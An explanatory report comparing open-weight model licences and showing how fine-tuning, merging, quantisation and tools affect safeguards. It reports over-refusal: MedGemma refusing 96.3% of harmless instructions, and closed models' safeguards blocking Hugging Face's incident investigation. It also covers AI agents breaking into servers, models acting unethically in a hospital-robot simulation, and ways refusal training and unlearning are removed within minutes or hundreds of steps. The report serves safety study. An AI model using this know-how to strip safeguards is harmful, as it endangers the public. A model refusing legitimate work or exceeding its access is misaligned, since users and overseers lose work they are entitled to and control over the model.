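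NVIDIA's Open Model License is looser in most respects. The version last modified on 24 October 2025 allows people to sell the model and anything they build on it, provided they follow NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms. But it also has a rule about safeguards that Google's main text lacks. Users automatically lose their rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a guardrail in the model without replacing it with a substantially similar one that suits their use.

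| | Gemma 3 | Nemotron 3 Nano at release | Mistral 3 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Gemma Terms of Use | NVIDIA Open Model License | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Use and modification | Free, within the use restrictions | Free, within the guardrail and ethics terms | Free | Free |
| Duties when sharing | Copy of the terms, notice of changes, attribution file, use restrictions in the new agreement | Copy of the licence, attribution file | Copy of the licence, notice of changes, existing notices | Copyright notice and licence text |
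| Forbidden uses | Google's list; anything illegal | Uses that conflict with NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms | None | None |
| Removing safeguards | No separate clause in the main text | Ends the user's rights unless they add a similar safeguard | Allowed | Allowed |
| Terms for derivative models | Must include Google's use restrictions | Modifier may choose, within limits | Modifier may choose, within limits | Modifier may choose, within limits |
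| When rights end | Google may end them for any breach | Automatically, on removing guardrails or suing over patents or copyright | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents | No termination clause |

### How far the terms reach

Google's broad definition of a Gemma derivative covers modified copies of the weights and any new model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma, even if the new model shares no weights with the original. The outputs themselves don't count as derivatives, so a person who publishes a story written with Gemma doesn't have to meet the licence's conditions for derivatives.

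NVIDIA had to follow these terms when it fine-tuned the 4B version of Gemma 3 to make Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, an external filter that checks text and images. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page from August 2026, users of the filter must follow Google's terms and prohibited-use policy as well as NVIDIA's chosen licence. The clause about derivatives therefore worked as it should, extending Google's restrictions to another large company's customers.

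NVIDIA's guardrail clause is probably passed on less reliably. People who make a derivative may offer it on different terms, as long as they obey the licence themselves. The licence's requirement to hand over a copy of the agreement refers to the original model and doesn't mention derivatives. Someone who receives a model after two or three rounds of modification may never learn that NVIDIA had a rule about guardrails.

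The wording of that rule is also both too broad and too narrow. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a company that adapted Nemotron to answer insurance questions could have reduced the "efficacy" of a guardrail and lost its licence without noticing. But NVIDIA also published the base model, which has had no refusal training. Someone who wants a Nemotron that never refuses can teach the base model to follow instructions. This takes more work than removing refusals from the finished model, but it probably wouldn't break the rule, because there seems to be no guardrail to remove.

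### Which licence covered Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA's pages name two different licences for Nemotron 3 Nano. The launch post and the copy of the model card in NVIDIA's software catalogue name the NVIDIA Open Model License, which has the guardrail clause. Press coverage names the same licence, including Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) and Winkler's longer review, *Innovative and almost completely open-source*. But another copy of the card, on the site where NVIDIA hosts the model, names the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License. A copy for users of Dell hardware has one name in its label and the other in its text.

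The licences have similar names but differ greatly. NVIDIA (2025) dated the Nemotron licence 15 December, the day it released Nano. This licence resembles Apache 2.0 and has no guardrail clause, ethics terms or list of forbidden uses. NVIDIA calls the permission irrevocable, and it ends only if the user sues, claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright.

NVIDIA most likely released Nano under the October licence and later switched it to the Nemotron one. It seems to have done the same with Nemotron 3 Super. When NVIDIA released Super in March 2026, VentureBeat's *Nvidia's new open weights Nemotron 3 Super combines three different* warned companies about the guardrail clause, and DeepLearning.AI's *Open-Source Speed Demon* also mentioned it. By August, NVIDIA listed both models under the Nemotron licence. None of these pages gives a date for the switch. Given the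 date on the Nemotron licence, NVIDIA may instead have meant to use it for Nano from the start and put the wrong name in its announcements.

The guardrail clause now has very little force for these two models. Someone who lost their rights by removing the refusals could presumably download the same weights under the newer licence and legally do the same thing. The model card still advises against removing guardrails without replacing them.

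Users could easily have missed the change. The download pages for Nano, Super and Ultra link to the licence text on another site instead of including it. NVIDIA notes in *LLM Info* that the linked terms can change without any visible change to the model's files. It also counts at least six licence labels across the Nemotron family and recommends checking the specific repository. A company that wants to prove which terms it accepted should save a copy of the licence on the day it downloads the model.

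NVIDIA licenses Nemotron's pretraining data much more strictly than the model. People who get approval may use the data only to train their own AI systems, and may not share it or keep it for any other purpose. NVIDIA can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which users have 14 days to delete all copies. Read literally, these terms would stop a safety researcher from searching the full data for dangerous material unless the search was part of training a model. A smaller sample of the pretraining data needs no approval, and most of the instruction-tuning data comes under a standard licence that permits reuse.

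### Can a developer enforce these terms?

Google or NVIDIA could sue someone who broke their terms for breach of contract or for copyright infringement.

For a contract claim, the developer has to show that the user agreed to the terms. This is fairly easy when someone downloads Gemma from Google's page on Hugging Face, where users have to accept the terms first. Both companies also state that anyone who uses the model agrees to the terms, and Google applies its terms to Gemma wherever the user got it. But American courts are generally more willing to enforce terms that someone clicked to accept than terms they may never have seen.

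To get damages, the developer would also have to show a loss. Google gives Gemma away, so it loses no sale when someone misuses it. If a fraudster uses Gemma to cheat pensioners, most of the loss falls on the pensioners, who have no contract to enforce. Google could still ask a court to order the fraudster to stop using the model, but an order would do little to stop someone who already ignores the criminal law.

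A developer could bring a copyright claim even against people who never agreed to its licence, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission. Someone who has lost their licence no longer has that permission. But nobody knows whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright covers works by human authors, and an algorithm sets the numbers in a language model. A developer can argue that its engineers made creative choices about the data and the training. If courts reject that argument, a person who never agreed to the terms won't need Google's permission to copy Gemma.

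### An anonymous repost

Suppose someone downloads Gemma 3 27B or Nemotron 3 Nano, trains away its refusals and posts the result on a model-sharing site under an invented username.

The developer probably wouldn't notice at first, because a downloaded model doesn't send data back. Gemma also has far too many variants for Google's staff to test by hand. If whoever posts the model advertises it as "uncensored Gemma", a search will find it. If they rename it and don't mention its origin, someone would have to compare its weights or behavior with the original to identify it.

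If Google does find the model, it would need to rely on the prohibited-use policy or on missing paperwork, because the main text of the Gemma terms has no clause against removing safeguards. An anonymous poster may well have left out the copy of the terms, the notice of changes or the use restrictions, and each omission is a breach. The case would be simpler under NVIDIA's October licence, since removing the refusals without a replacement ended the poster's rights. Under the Nemotron licence, NVIDIA would have no grounds for complaint as long as the poster included the licence and kept the notices.

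The next difficulty is finding the poster. The site may have only an email address, and Google might need a court order to get even that. The poster may live in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Google's best option is to ask the site to take the model down, citing the breach and perhaps claiming copyright. That could work within days, but anyone who has already downloaded the model will still have it and can post it again.

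Someone who posts M2 on a model-hosting site under the MIT licence only has to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. MiniMax could still ask the site to remove the model, and the site could agree under its own rules, but MiniMax couldn't claim that the poster had broken the licence. If the poster forgot the notice, they could fix the breach by adding a text file that contains it.

In this example, the stricter licences do little more than give the developer a better argument when it asks for a takedown. That still helps, because a site that hosts a huge number of models will probably act faster on a specific licence breach than on a complaint that a model is dangerous.

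### Legal rules and technical barriers

A licence has no effect on how a model works. A Gemma file gives the same answers whether or not its user follows Google's terms. A technical barrier, by contrast, makes misuse harder even for people who don't care about the law, although they may find a way around it.

Google's terms give the company a right that it mostly can't exercise. They allow it to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes violates the agreement. Google can do this on its own cloud by closing an account, but it has no way to shut off a model running on a computer that someone else owns, perhaps without an internet connection.

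I think use restrictions still have some value, because most users are neither criminals, who will ignore them, nor so careful that they don't need them.

A bank's lawyers will read the licence before its engineers build anything, and VentureBeat listed NVIDIA's guardrail clause among the "red lines" that production teams must watch. Hosting companies matter even more, because Google makes them include its restrictions in their own agreements. This gives a host a contractual reason to suspend a customer who uses Gemma for fraud, and unlike Google, the host may be able to see the fraud happening. Use restrictions work best when people reach the model through a company, and they have almost no effect on someone running a private copy.

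### How the terms changed in 2026

All four developers changed their terms for later models, in different directions.

| Developer | Later models | Terms | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No use restrictions |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra and the Nemotron 3.5 models | OpenMDW 1.1 | No guardrail clause |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | MiniMax Model License | New list of forbidden uses |
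| Mistral | Large 4 | Separate licence for companies that offer it as a service | New commercial condition |

Google licenses Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, while its older terms still apply to earlier Gemma models. Gemma 4 is more capable than Gemma 3, so Google relaxed its rules as the possible harm from misuse grew. The change is hard to explain as a safety measure and makes more sense as a way to win users, since companies' lawyers already know Apache 2.0 and don't have to work out whether a product might breach Google's list of prohibited uses. The loss to safety is probably small because Google could do little to enforce the old terms, but hosts no longer have to pass on any restrictions on use.

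NVIDIA went the same way in several steps. For Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a version that also takes images, audio and video, NVIDIA (2026) wrote another licence without a guardrail clause. It then adopted OpenMDW, a permissive model licence from the Linux Foundation, starting with Ultra in June, and used it again for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) in August. NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to remove restrictions, because a clause that worries a customer's lawyers could lose it hardware sales. According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, at a time when Chinese developers are making theirs run well on other companies' chips.

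The Nemotron licence still requires users to indemnify NVIDIA against third-party claims over their use of the model. The clause that ends the rights of people who sue now also covers lawsuits over the model's output, which the October text didn't mention.

MiniMax moved the other way with its licence for M2.5, dated 13 February 2026, which forbids nine kinds of use, including military purposes, harming minors and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights (MiniMax, 2026). MiniMax can end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, and disputes go to arbitration in Singapore. The licence sets no fee and doesn't require permission for commercial use, so it wouldn't bring in revenue directly.

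M2.5's list of prohibited uses isn't a very convincing safety policy either. It doesn't name cyberattacks or biological weapons, and covers them only through broad bans, such as those on breaking the law and on harming any individual or entity. It also forbids users to "disparage" them, so asking M2.5 to write a scathing restaurant review would breach it. The rules look more like the company's attempt to distance itself from whatever its users might do. The military ban is the most substantial of them, since much military work is legal and a ban on illegal use wouldn't cover it.

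Mistral's condition for Large 4 is the most clearly commercial of these changes. Hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer Mistral's earlier open models in competition with Mistral's own service, without paying Mistral. A company that wants to offer Large 4 in the same way will need a separate licence, for which Mistral can charge.

This may still be more useful for safety than a list of forbidden uses. Hosts are few, easy to find and worth suing, and Mistral has a financial reason to notice when one offers the model without permission. Mistral could also use the negotiations to require hosts to watch for misuse or cut off abusive customers. But outsiders may never learn whether the contracts include such terms, and people who run Large 4 on their own servers won't need to sign one.

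## What a downstream user can change

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can change its behaviour through anything from the system prompt to the weights themselves. The quickest changes take a few seconds, and the largest need a data centre. All of them have ordinary uses, but some can weaken the model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it.

| Change | What it alters | Rough cost | Ordinary use |
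|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | The text around each request, or how the program picks the next token | Almost nothing | Giving a chatbot a role and a tone |
| External filters | The checks on inputs and outputs | Running a second, usually smaller model | Keeping violent images out of a school app |
| Numerical precision | How finely the file records each weight | Minutes to hours on one machine | Fitting a model onto a smaller computer |
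| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | From hours on a gaming card to days on several servers | Teaching a model a company's tasks and formats |
| Merging | The weights, by arithmetic on two or more models | Minutes, with no training | Combining the skills of two variants |
| Continued pretraining | Usually all the weights | Days or weeks on many processors | Adding a language or a branch of science |
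| Distillation | The weights of a different model | Generating the training text and training the other model | Getting a smaller, faster model |
| Connection to tools | What the model can read and do, but not its weights | Some programming | Web research, writing and running code |

### Instructions, filters and rounding

The operator of a chatbot usually puts text called a system prompt before every conversation to set the model's role and rules. A company that hosts a model can write this prompt and stop customers from editing it. A user who runs a private copy controls the entire prompt.

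Users can reword a model's instructions for free, but this may do little to reduce harmful behavior and can make the model refuse harmless requests. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They then added reminders to behave responsibly for the 17 models that had acted unethically more than 80% of the time. The average rate of unethical behavior fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, the 4B version of MedGemma, which Google made from Gemma 3 for medical use, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

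A downstream user can just as easily add or leave out safety filters. A school could use Google's ShieldGemma 2 to screen the images that pupils send to one of Mistral's Ministral models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes how Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters. This was a sensible choice because the results apply to the model that people download.

Quantising a model to 4 bits, as Google and Mistral did with some of theirs, changes nearly every weight slightly. Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes that can impair a model's safety, along with pruning, which removes some of the weights. A safety test of the 16-bit model is good evidence of how the 4-bit version will behave, but not a guarantee.

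### Low-rank fine-tuning

Users can fine-tune a general model for specialist tasks. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), for example, describes adapting a model to industrial 3D printing. NVIDIA encourages this kind of work with Nemotron 3 Nano and has also published NeMo Gym, a library of practice environments in which a model attempts a task and a program checks the result.

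Fine-tuning every weight in a model usually requires storing three more numbers for each weight: the latest suggested adjustment and two running averages of past adjustments. For Gemma 3 27B, these 81 billion extra numbers take up 162 GB at two bytes each, on top of 54 GB for the weights themselves. Holding all 216 GB requires at least three data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each.

Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, avoids most of this cost. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

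W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the user chooses a rank of 16. A then has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A condenses the 4,096 numbers entering the layer into 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction to the layer's 4,096 outputs. The number of trained values is:

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values, and the user trains only 0.8% as many. The correction can vary in only 16 independent directions. This is often enough, because the model already learned the language and much of the subject from trillions of tokens in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly changes how it uses that knowledge.

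According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the memory for adjustments and averages shrinks to three numbers for each value in B and A. If B and A had 0.4% as many values as Gemma 3 27B, the adjustments and averages would need about 0.65 GB instead of 162 GB. The original, frozen weights still have to be in memory, which is why *LoRA* reports a 10,000-fold cut in trained parameters for GPT-3 but only a threefold cut in memory. Users can reduce the memory for the original weights by rounding them to 4 bits.

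Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three small models, including Google's older Gemma-2 2B, by training them on 9,502 to 15,000 examples from healthcare, law or finance. The training changed a number of values equal to 0.24% to 0.41% of each model's total and needed 6 to 10 GB of memory on a gaming graphics card first sold in 2018.

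The trained matrices, called an adapter, fit in a small file. One of Paramkusham's adapters had 4.5 million values, or about 9 megabytes at 16 bits each. Users can share the adapter separately or permanently add BA to W, after which the model runs as fast as the original.

### Merging, continued pretraining and distillation

Two models that descend from the same original have matching layouts, so a user can average their weights. A hobbyist might combine a Gemma variant that is good at Finnish with one that is good at law. This needs no training data, but the result is hard to predict.

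Paramkusham trained a "safety" adapter on 10,000 preferred responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Applied alone to Gemma-2 2B, it raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%, probably because most of the preferred responses were helpful answers rather than refusals. Paramkusham also combined safety adapters with others trained for health, law or finance. One mathematical method of combining them raised the non-refusal rate of the two safety-trained models by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and another raised it by 1.3.

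Continued pretraining resumes the original next-token training on new text, such as medical journals or a language the developer neglected. A model can learn more this way than through a small adapter, but it may lose some of what it learned earlier. Nemotron's users can mix in some of NVIDIA's published data to limit this loss, while users of the other three families have to find a substitute. Mistral AI sells a service that will "fine-tune or fully adapt" its models for customers who can't do the work themselves.

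In distillation, a user trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, as NVIDIA did for some of Nemotron's training. MiniMax has been accused of distilling a competitor's model. People who run the weights themselves can record the probability of every possible next token, which gives the new model more to learn from than the text alone. The new model won't necessarily learn to refuse harmful requests, because its maker can leave refusals out of the training examples.

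### Connection to tools

A user can give a model a search engine, a command line or control of a machine without changing its weights. MiniMax advertises M2 mainly for this use, and NVIDIA designed Nemotron 3 for groups of agents that call tools and check one another's work.

Tools can make up for knowledge a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper with the relevant information. A search engine could supply the same material, so a developer can't be sure that leaving dangerous text out of the training data will keep the model from using it.

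A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still act on them when it controls a robot. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital simulation, the median open-weight model acted unethically in response to 72.8% of the harmful instructions, compared with 23.7% for closed models. These figures probably overstate how often a model knowingly does harm. One instruction, for example, was to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine, which a robot could reasonably take for a normal request. But all the models received the same instructions, so ambiguous wording doesn't easily explain why the open ones did so much worse.

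NVIDIA has published nearly 11,000 records of agents at work to help researchers study such problems. Agent developers need this kind of evidence because they can't learn which commands a model will run by testing its chat answers.

### Why base models matter

The base versions of Mistral Large 3, Ministral 3, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano have had little or no refusal training, so a person who starts from one may have no safeguard to remove. Turning a base model into an assistant requires examples of instructions and answers, which are plentiful in public datasets. NVIDIA announced 13 million samples for this stage and the reinforcement learning that follows. An assistant trained on such data will learn to refuse only if some examples include refusals. In Paramkusham's tests, TinyLlama 1B, an existing chat model, refused none of the 200 harmful requests.

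*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with the instruction-tuned one. The base model scored 17.5 points lower on tests of harmful requests, 34.5 points lower on resistance to cyber misuse, and 13.5 points lower on knowledge and reasoning. Without further training, it was therefore less capable as well as less careful.

Developers still have good reasons to publish base models. A company can train its own style of assistant without the habits the developer trained into the finished model, and researchers can study what refusal training changed. Base models can also help preserve safeguards. The SafeLoRA method compares a model's weights before and after safety training, then adjusts a user's low-rank changes to interfere less with what that training changed. M2's users can't apply it in this form because it needs both versions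 and MiniMax published only the finished model.

Withholding the base model gives limited protection in any case, because people can also remove refusals from an instruction-tuned model.

### Losing safeguards by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that users could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless, commonly used data, though harmful data weakened them more.

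In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
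| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

More than 52% of Llama's answers were still unsafe when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 100 examples that seemed to conflict least with safety training. The model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Copying the final layer's activity from a safe model into its fine-tuned version restored 96.9% of the original preference for beginning with a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) also found that fine-tuned models could still make this distinction but had become more likely to comply with harmful requests. This may explain why, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples was enough to bring unsafe answers down to 0%.

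Guo and colleagues' training cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. A company would probably notice that drop and start again. But 100 examples removed most of Qwen's refusals while lowering its MMLU score by less than five points. A company that tested only the model's usefulness could easily have released it.

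The evidence on low-rank fine-tuning is more reassuring, though not consistent. In Paramkusham's two safety-trained models, the share of harmful requests not refused rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after medical training. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after low-rank training on school mathematics. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) covers four models trained with low-rank adapters on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then declined. Both 8B models ended about as safe as they began, but the 1B Llama model became less safe.

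Some of the disagreement comes from measurement errors. Paramkusham first reported that legal training had raised Llama 3.2 1B's non-refusal rate to 70.2%, but the program that counted refusals had missed phrases like "I can't" with a curly apostrophe. The corrected figure was 10.2%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automated judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe.

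Fine-tuned models already in circulation also vary in safety. Nakao and Takemoto found that only seven of 14 medical models were safer than their general-purpose counterparts. MedGemma was less safe than its Gemma 3 counterpart at 4B and safer at 27B. Han and Takahashi found that safety fell by an average of 4.9 points across eight Llama-3.2-1B variants, but they counted the base model as a variant. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. Their sample also included deliberately unsafe variants, and one ordinary variant had improved.

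The choice of data may explain part of this variation. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found, in tests that included Gemma 2, that safeguards lasted longer when the safety-training data was less similar to the user's fine-tuning data. Nemotron users can partly check this similarity because NVIDIA published much of the model's instruction-tuning data. Users of the other models have to fine-tune them and test whether the safeguards last.

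Low-rank tuning for a narrow task probably does little damage on average, but the exceptions are large enough that users should test refusals after every change. Repairing a damaged model may take little work. Han and Takahashi extracted a small adapter from the original instruction-tuned Llama and applied it to the variants without further training. Average safety rose by 8.5 points, more than the variants had lost, although the researchers don't claim the repair would withstand a deliberate attack.

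### Responsibility in a chain of derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a working definition of a derivative model as one that starts with another model's weights, which someone then trains, rounds or merges. A model with the same design but newly trained weights doesn't count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and shows one IBM model with 146 derivatives. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models, including Gemma 3 1B.

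Suppose a company fine-tunes Gemma 3 on medical questions and publishes the result. A hobbyist merges it with a variant that writes better French, someone else rounds the merged model's weights to 4 bits, and a clinic connects that version to its appointment system. If the system then gives a patient dangerous advice, the cause could be Google's original training, any of the later changes or the clinic's instructions. Google never saw the final model, and the clinic may not know how the earlier versions were made. The people who modified the model may have tested only the skill they wanted to improve.

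Small losses in safety can also build up when several people modify a model in turn. Each person might accept a slight loss from their own change without knowing how much earlier changes had already reduced the model's safety. Even routine file handling adds small errors. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) estimates that adding an adapter to a 4-bit model and rounding it again introduces a relative error of about 0.1–0.3% each time.

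*SafeTune* (2026) presents a library for measuring and repairing such losses, and describes the developer who did the fine-tuning as best placed to use it. That is sensible for a single change, since this developer has the training data and the model from before and after. In a longer chain, no one person has all the versions. The clinic is best placed to test the finished system because only it knows which tools and instructions it added, but it may lack the expertise to do so. The law may assign responsibility differently, and Casper and colleagues note that accountability is harder to determine when a chain crosses several jurisdictions.

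Records of each change would help, but people can omit or falsify them. Researchers can also recover some of a model's history from its weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that compares related models to work out which came first. With all the available relatives, it distinguished the original model from a merged descendant at least 97.5% of the time, and it also worked on models rounded to 8 bits. In the clinic's case, this could show that the model came from Gemma 3. It couldn't identify the two variants the hobbyist merged, so the clinic still wouldn't know whose training to investigate.

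## How well safeguards survive after release

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but some users remove them on purpose. How much work this takes depends mostly on where the developer put the safeguards. An external filter takes no work to remove, because the user can leave it out. Refusal training and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model after it has learned it) change the weights, and people who have the weights can usually undo those changes. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up longest in tests, though users can still give the model the missing material.

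| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it does | What a user with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | A separate program or model | Blocks harmful requests or answers | Leave it out |
| Refusal training | The weights, after pretraining | Makes a refusal more likely than a harmful answer | Reverse it, often within minutes |
| Unlearning | The weights, after pretraining | Disrupts what the model learned about a subject | Restore the knowledge with a little training |
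| Training-data filtering | The pretraining text | Keeps the model from learning the subject | Teach it the subject, or put the facts in the prompt |

### External filters

Customers of a hosted service can't skip its filters, because the host runs them on its own computers. Casper and colleagues think that releasing such tools with an open model is very valuable, but that anyone who runs a downloaded copy can trivially disable them.

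Filters also complicate comparisons between open and closed models. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) sent harmful requests to five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through GitHub's Copilot. For 22 prompts, Copilot returned nothing on three separate tries, and Bugaud counted these as refusals. Extra filtering blocked so many requests to GPT-5.2 that Bugaud calls the results for that model exploratory. The closed models looked much safer than the open ones in the same study, but some of that difference may come from the software around the closed models.

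When a company hosts an open-weight model, a filter can still protect the public as long as the company wants to keep the filter. For example, a host that runs Gemma 3 behind ShieldGemma 2 can block certain images its customers submit.

### Refusal training

Refusal training makes a refusal the most likely response to a harmful request, but it doesn't delete the knowledge the model would need to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and those abilities as quick to bring back with further training. This would explain why 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

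People who set out to remove refusals can do it even faster. In May 2026, the Financial Times reported on tests it had run with Alice, an AI safety group. The Irish Times also published the report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used free software and no specialist hardware to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal poison.

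The ten-minute figure applies only to Llama 3.3. The tests also included an altered version of Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The report doesn't give the size of that model or how long it took to alter. The maker of the software claimed to have removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

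These tests show that the altered models will answer, but not how often the answers are right or whether they would help someone more than a web search. Google had concluded that Gemma 3 had little knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and removing refusals doesn't add any. The stories, however, take no expertise to write, and the harm is in the text itself.

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need those ten minutes, because they can download one that someone else has already altered and posted. The software's maker told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in reporting large numbers, and a download count doesn't show how many people use a model. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports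 that a search of Hugging Face for models with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 results.

Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds adequate protections. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta suggested that the companies expect refusals to survive after release.

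Some people have good reasons to want a model that refuses less, because a refusal that stops a criminal from analysing malicious code can also stop a victim from doing so. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

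### Unlearning

The main weakness of refusal training is that dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Unlearning is meant to fix this. In circuit breaking, a well-known unlearning method, the developer trains small adapters to make the model's internal activity on dangerous text unrelated to what it was before, so that the model can't use what it learned. The adapters are also trained to leave its activity on harmless text unchanged. A variant also disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out hidden knowledge and train against it.

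Researchers measure how well this lasts by retraining the model on the forbidden subject and counting the steps until the knowledge returns. A step is one update to the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the recovery time as

τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

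Here θₜ is the set of weights after t steps, L is the model's average error on the attacker's data, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as a success. The result depends on the attack, since one choice of data or training settings may take ten times as many steps as another. A developer who wants to guarantee a minimum recovery time must therefore consider the fastest attack available.

By this measure, unlearning has done badly. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Developers often say their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The gap is smaller than it looks because each step uses a batch of examples. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps use 4,800 examples.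 Still, several hundred steps is very little training, and the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Circuit breaking can also fail without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, not specifically about biological weapons, and the protection quickly stopped working. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could unknowingly restore the dangerous knowledge.

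### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models by excluding related material from the training text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on this filtered text and others on ordinary text. The models otherwise had the same design and amount of training, so differences between them should come mainly from the missing documents.

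The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a further check. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was actually about dangerous biology. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

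For the main pretraining text, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list had flagged, 8.42% of the total. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned about biological threats with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects close to weapons work but aren't dangerous themselves. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance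 on this version.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over about 10,000 steps, to teach them what they had missed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking. Training on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of this kind may cost only tens of dollars in computing.

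Finding the text may be the attacker's larger problem. The attack used papers that other researchers had already gathered, and those researchers said making their datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think a similar collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to gather than the relatively harmless papers used here. But nobody has measured how good the collection has to be, and a well-funded group would need to make it only once.

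### What filtering can't prevent

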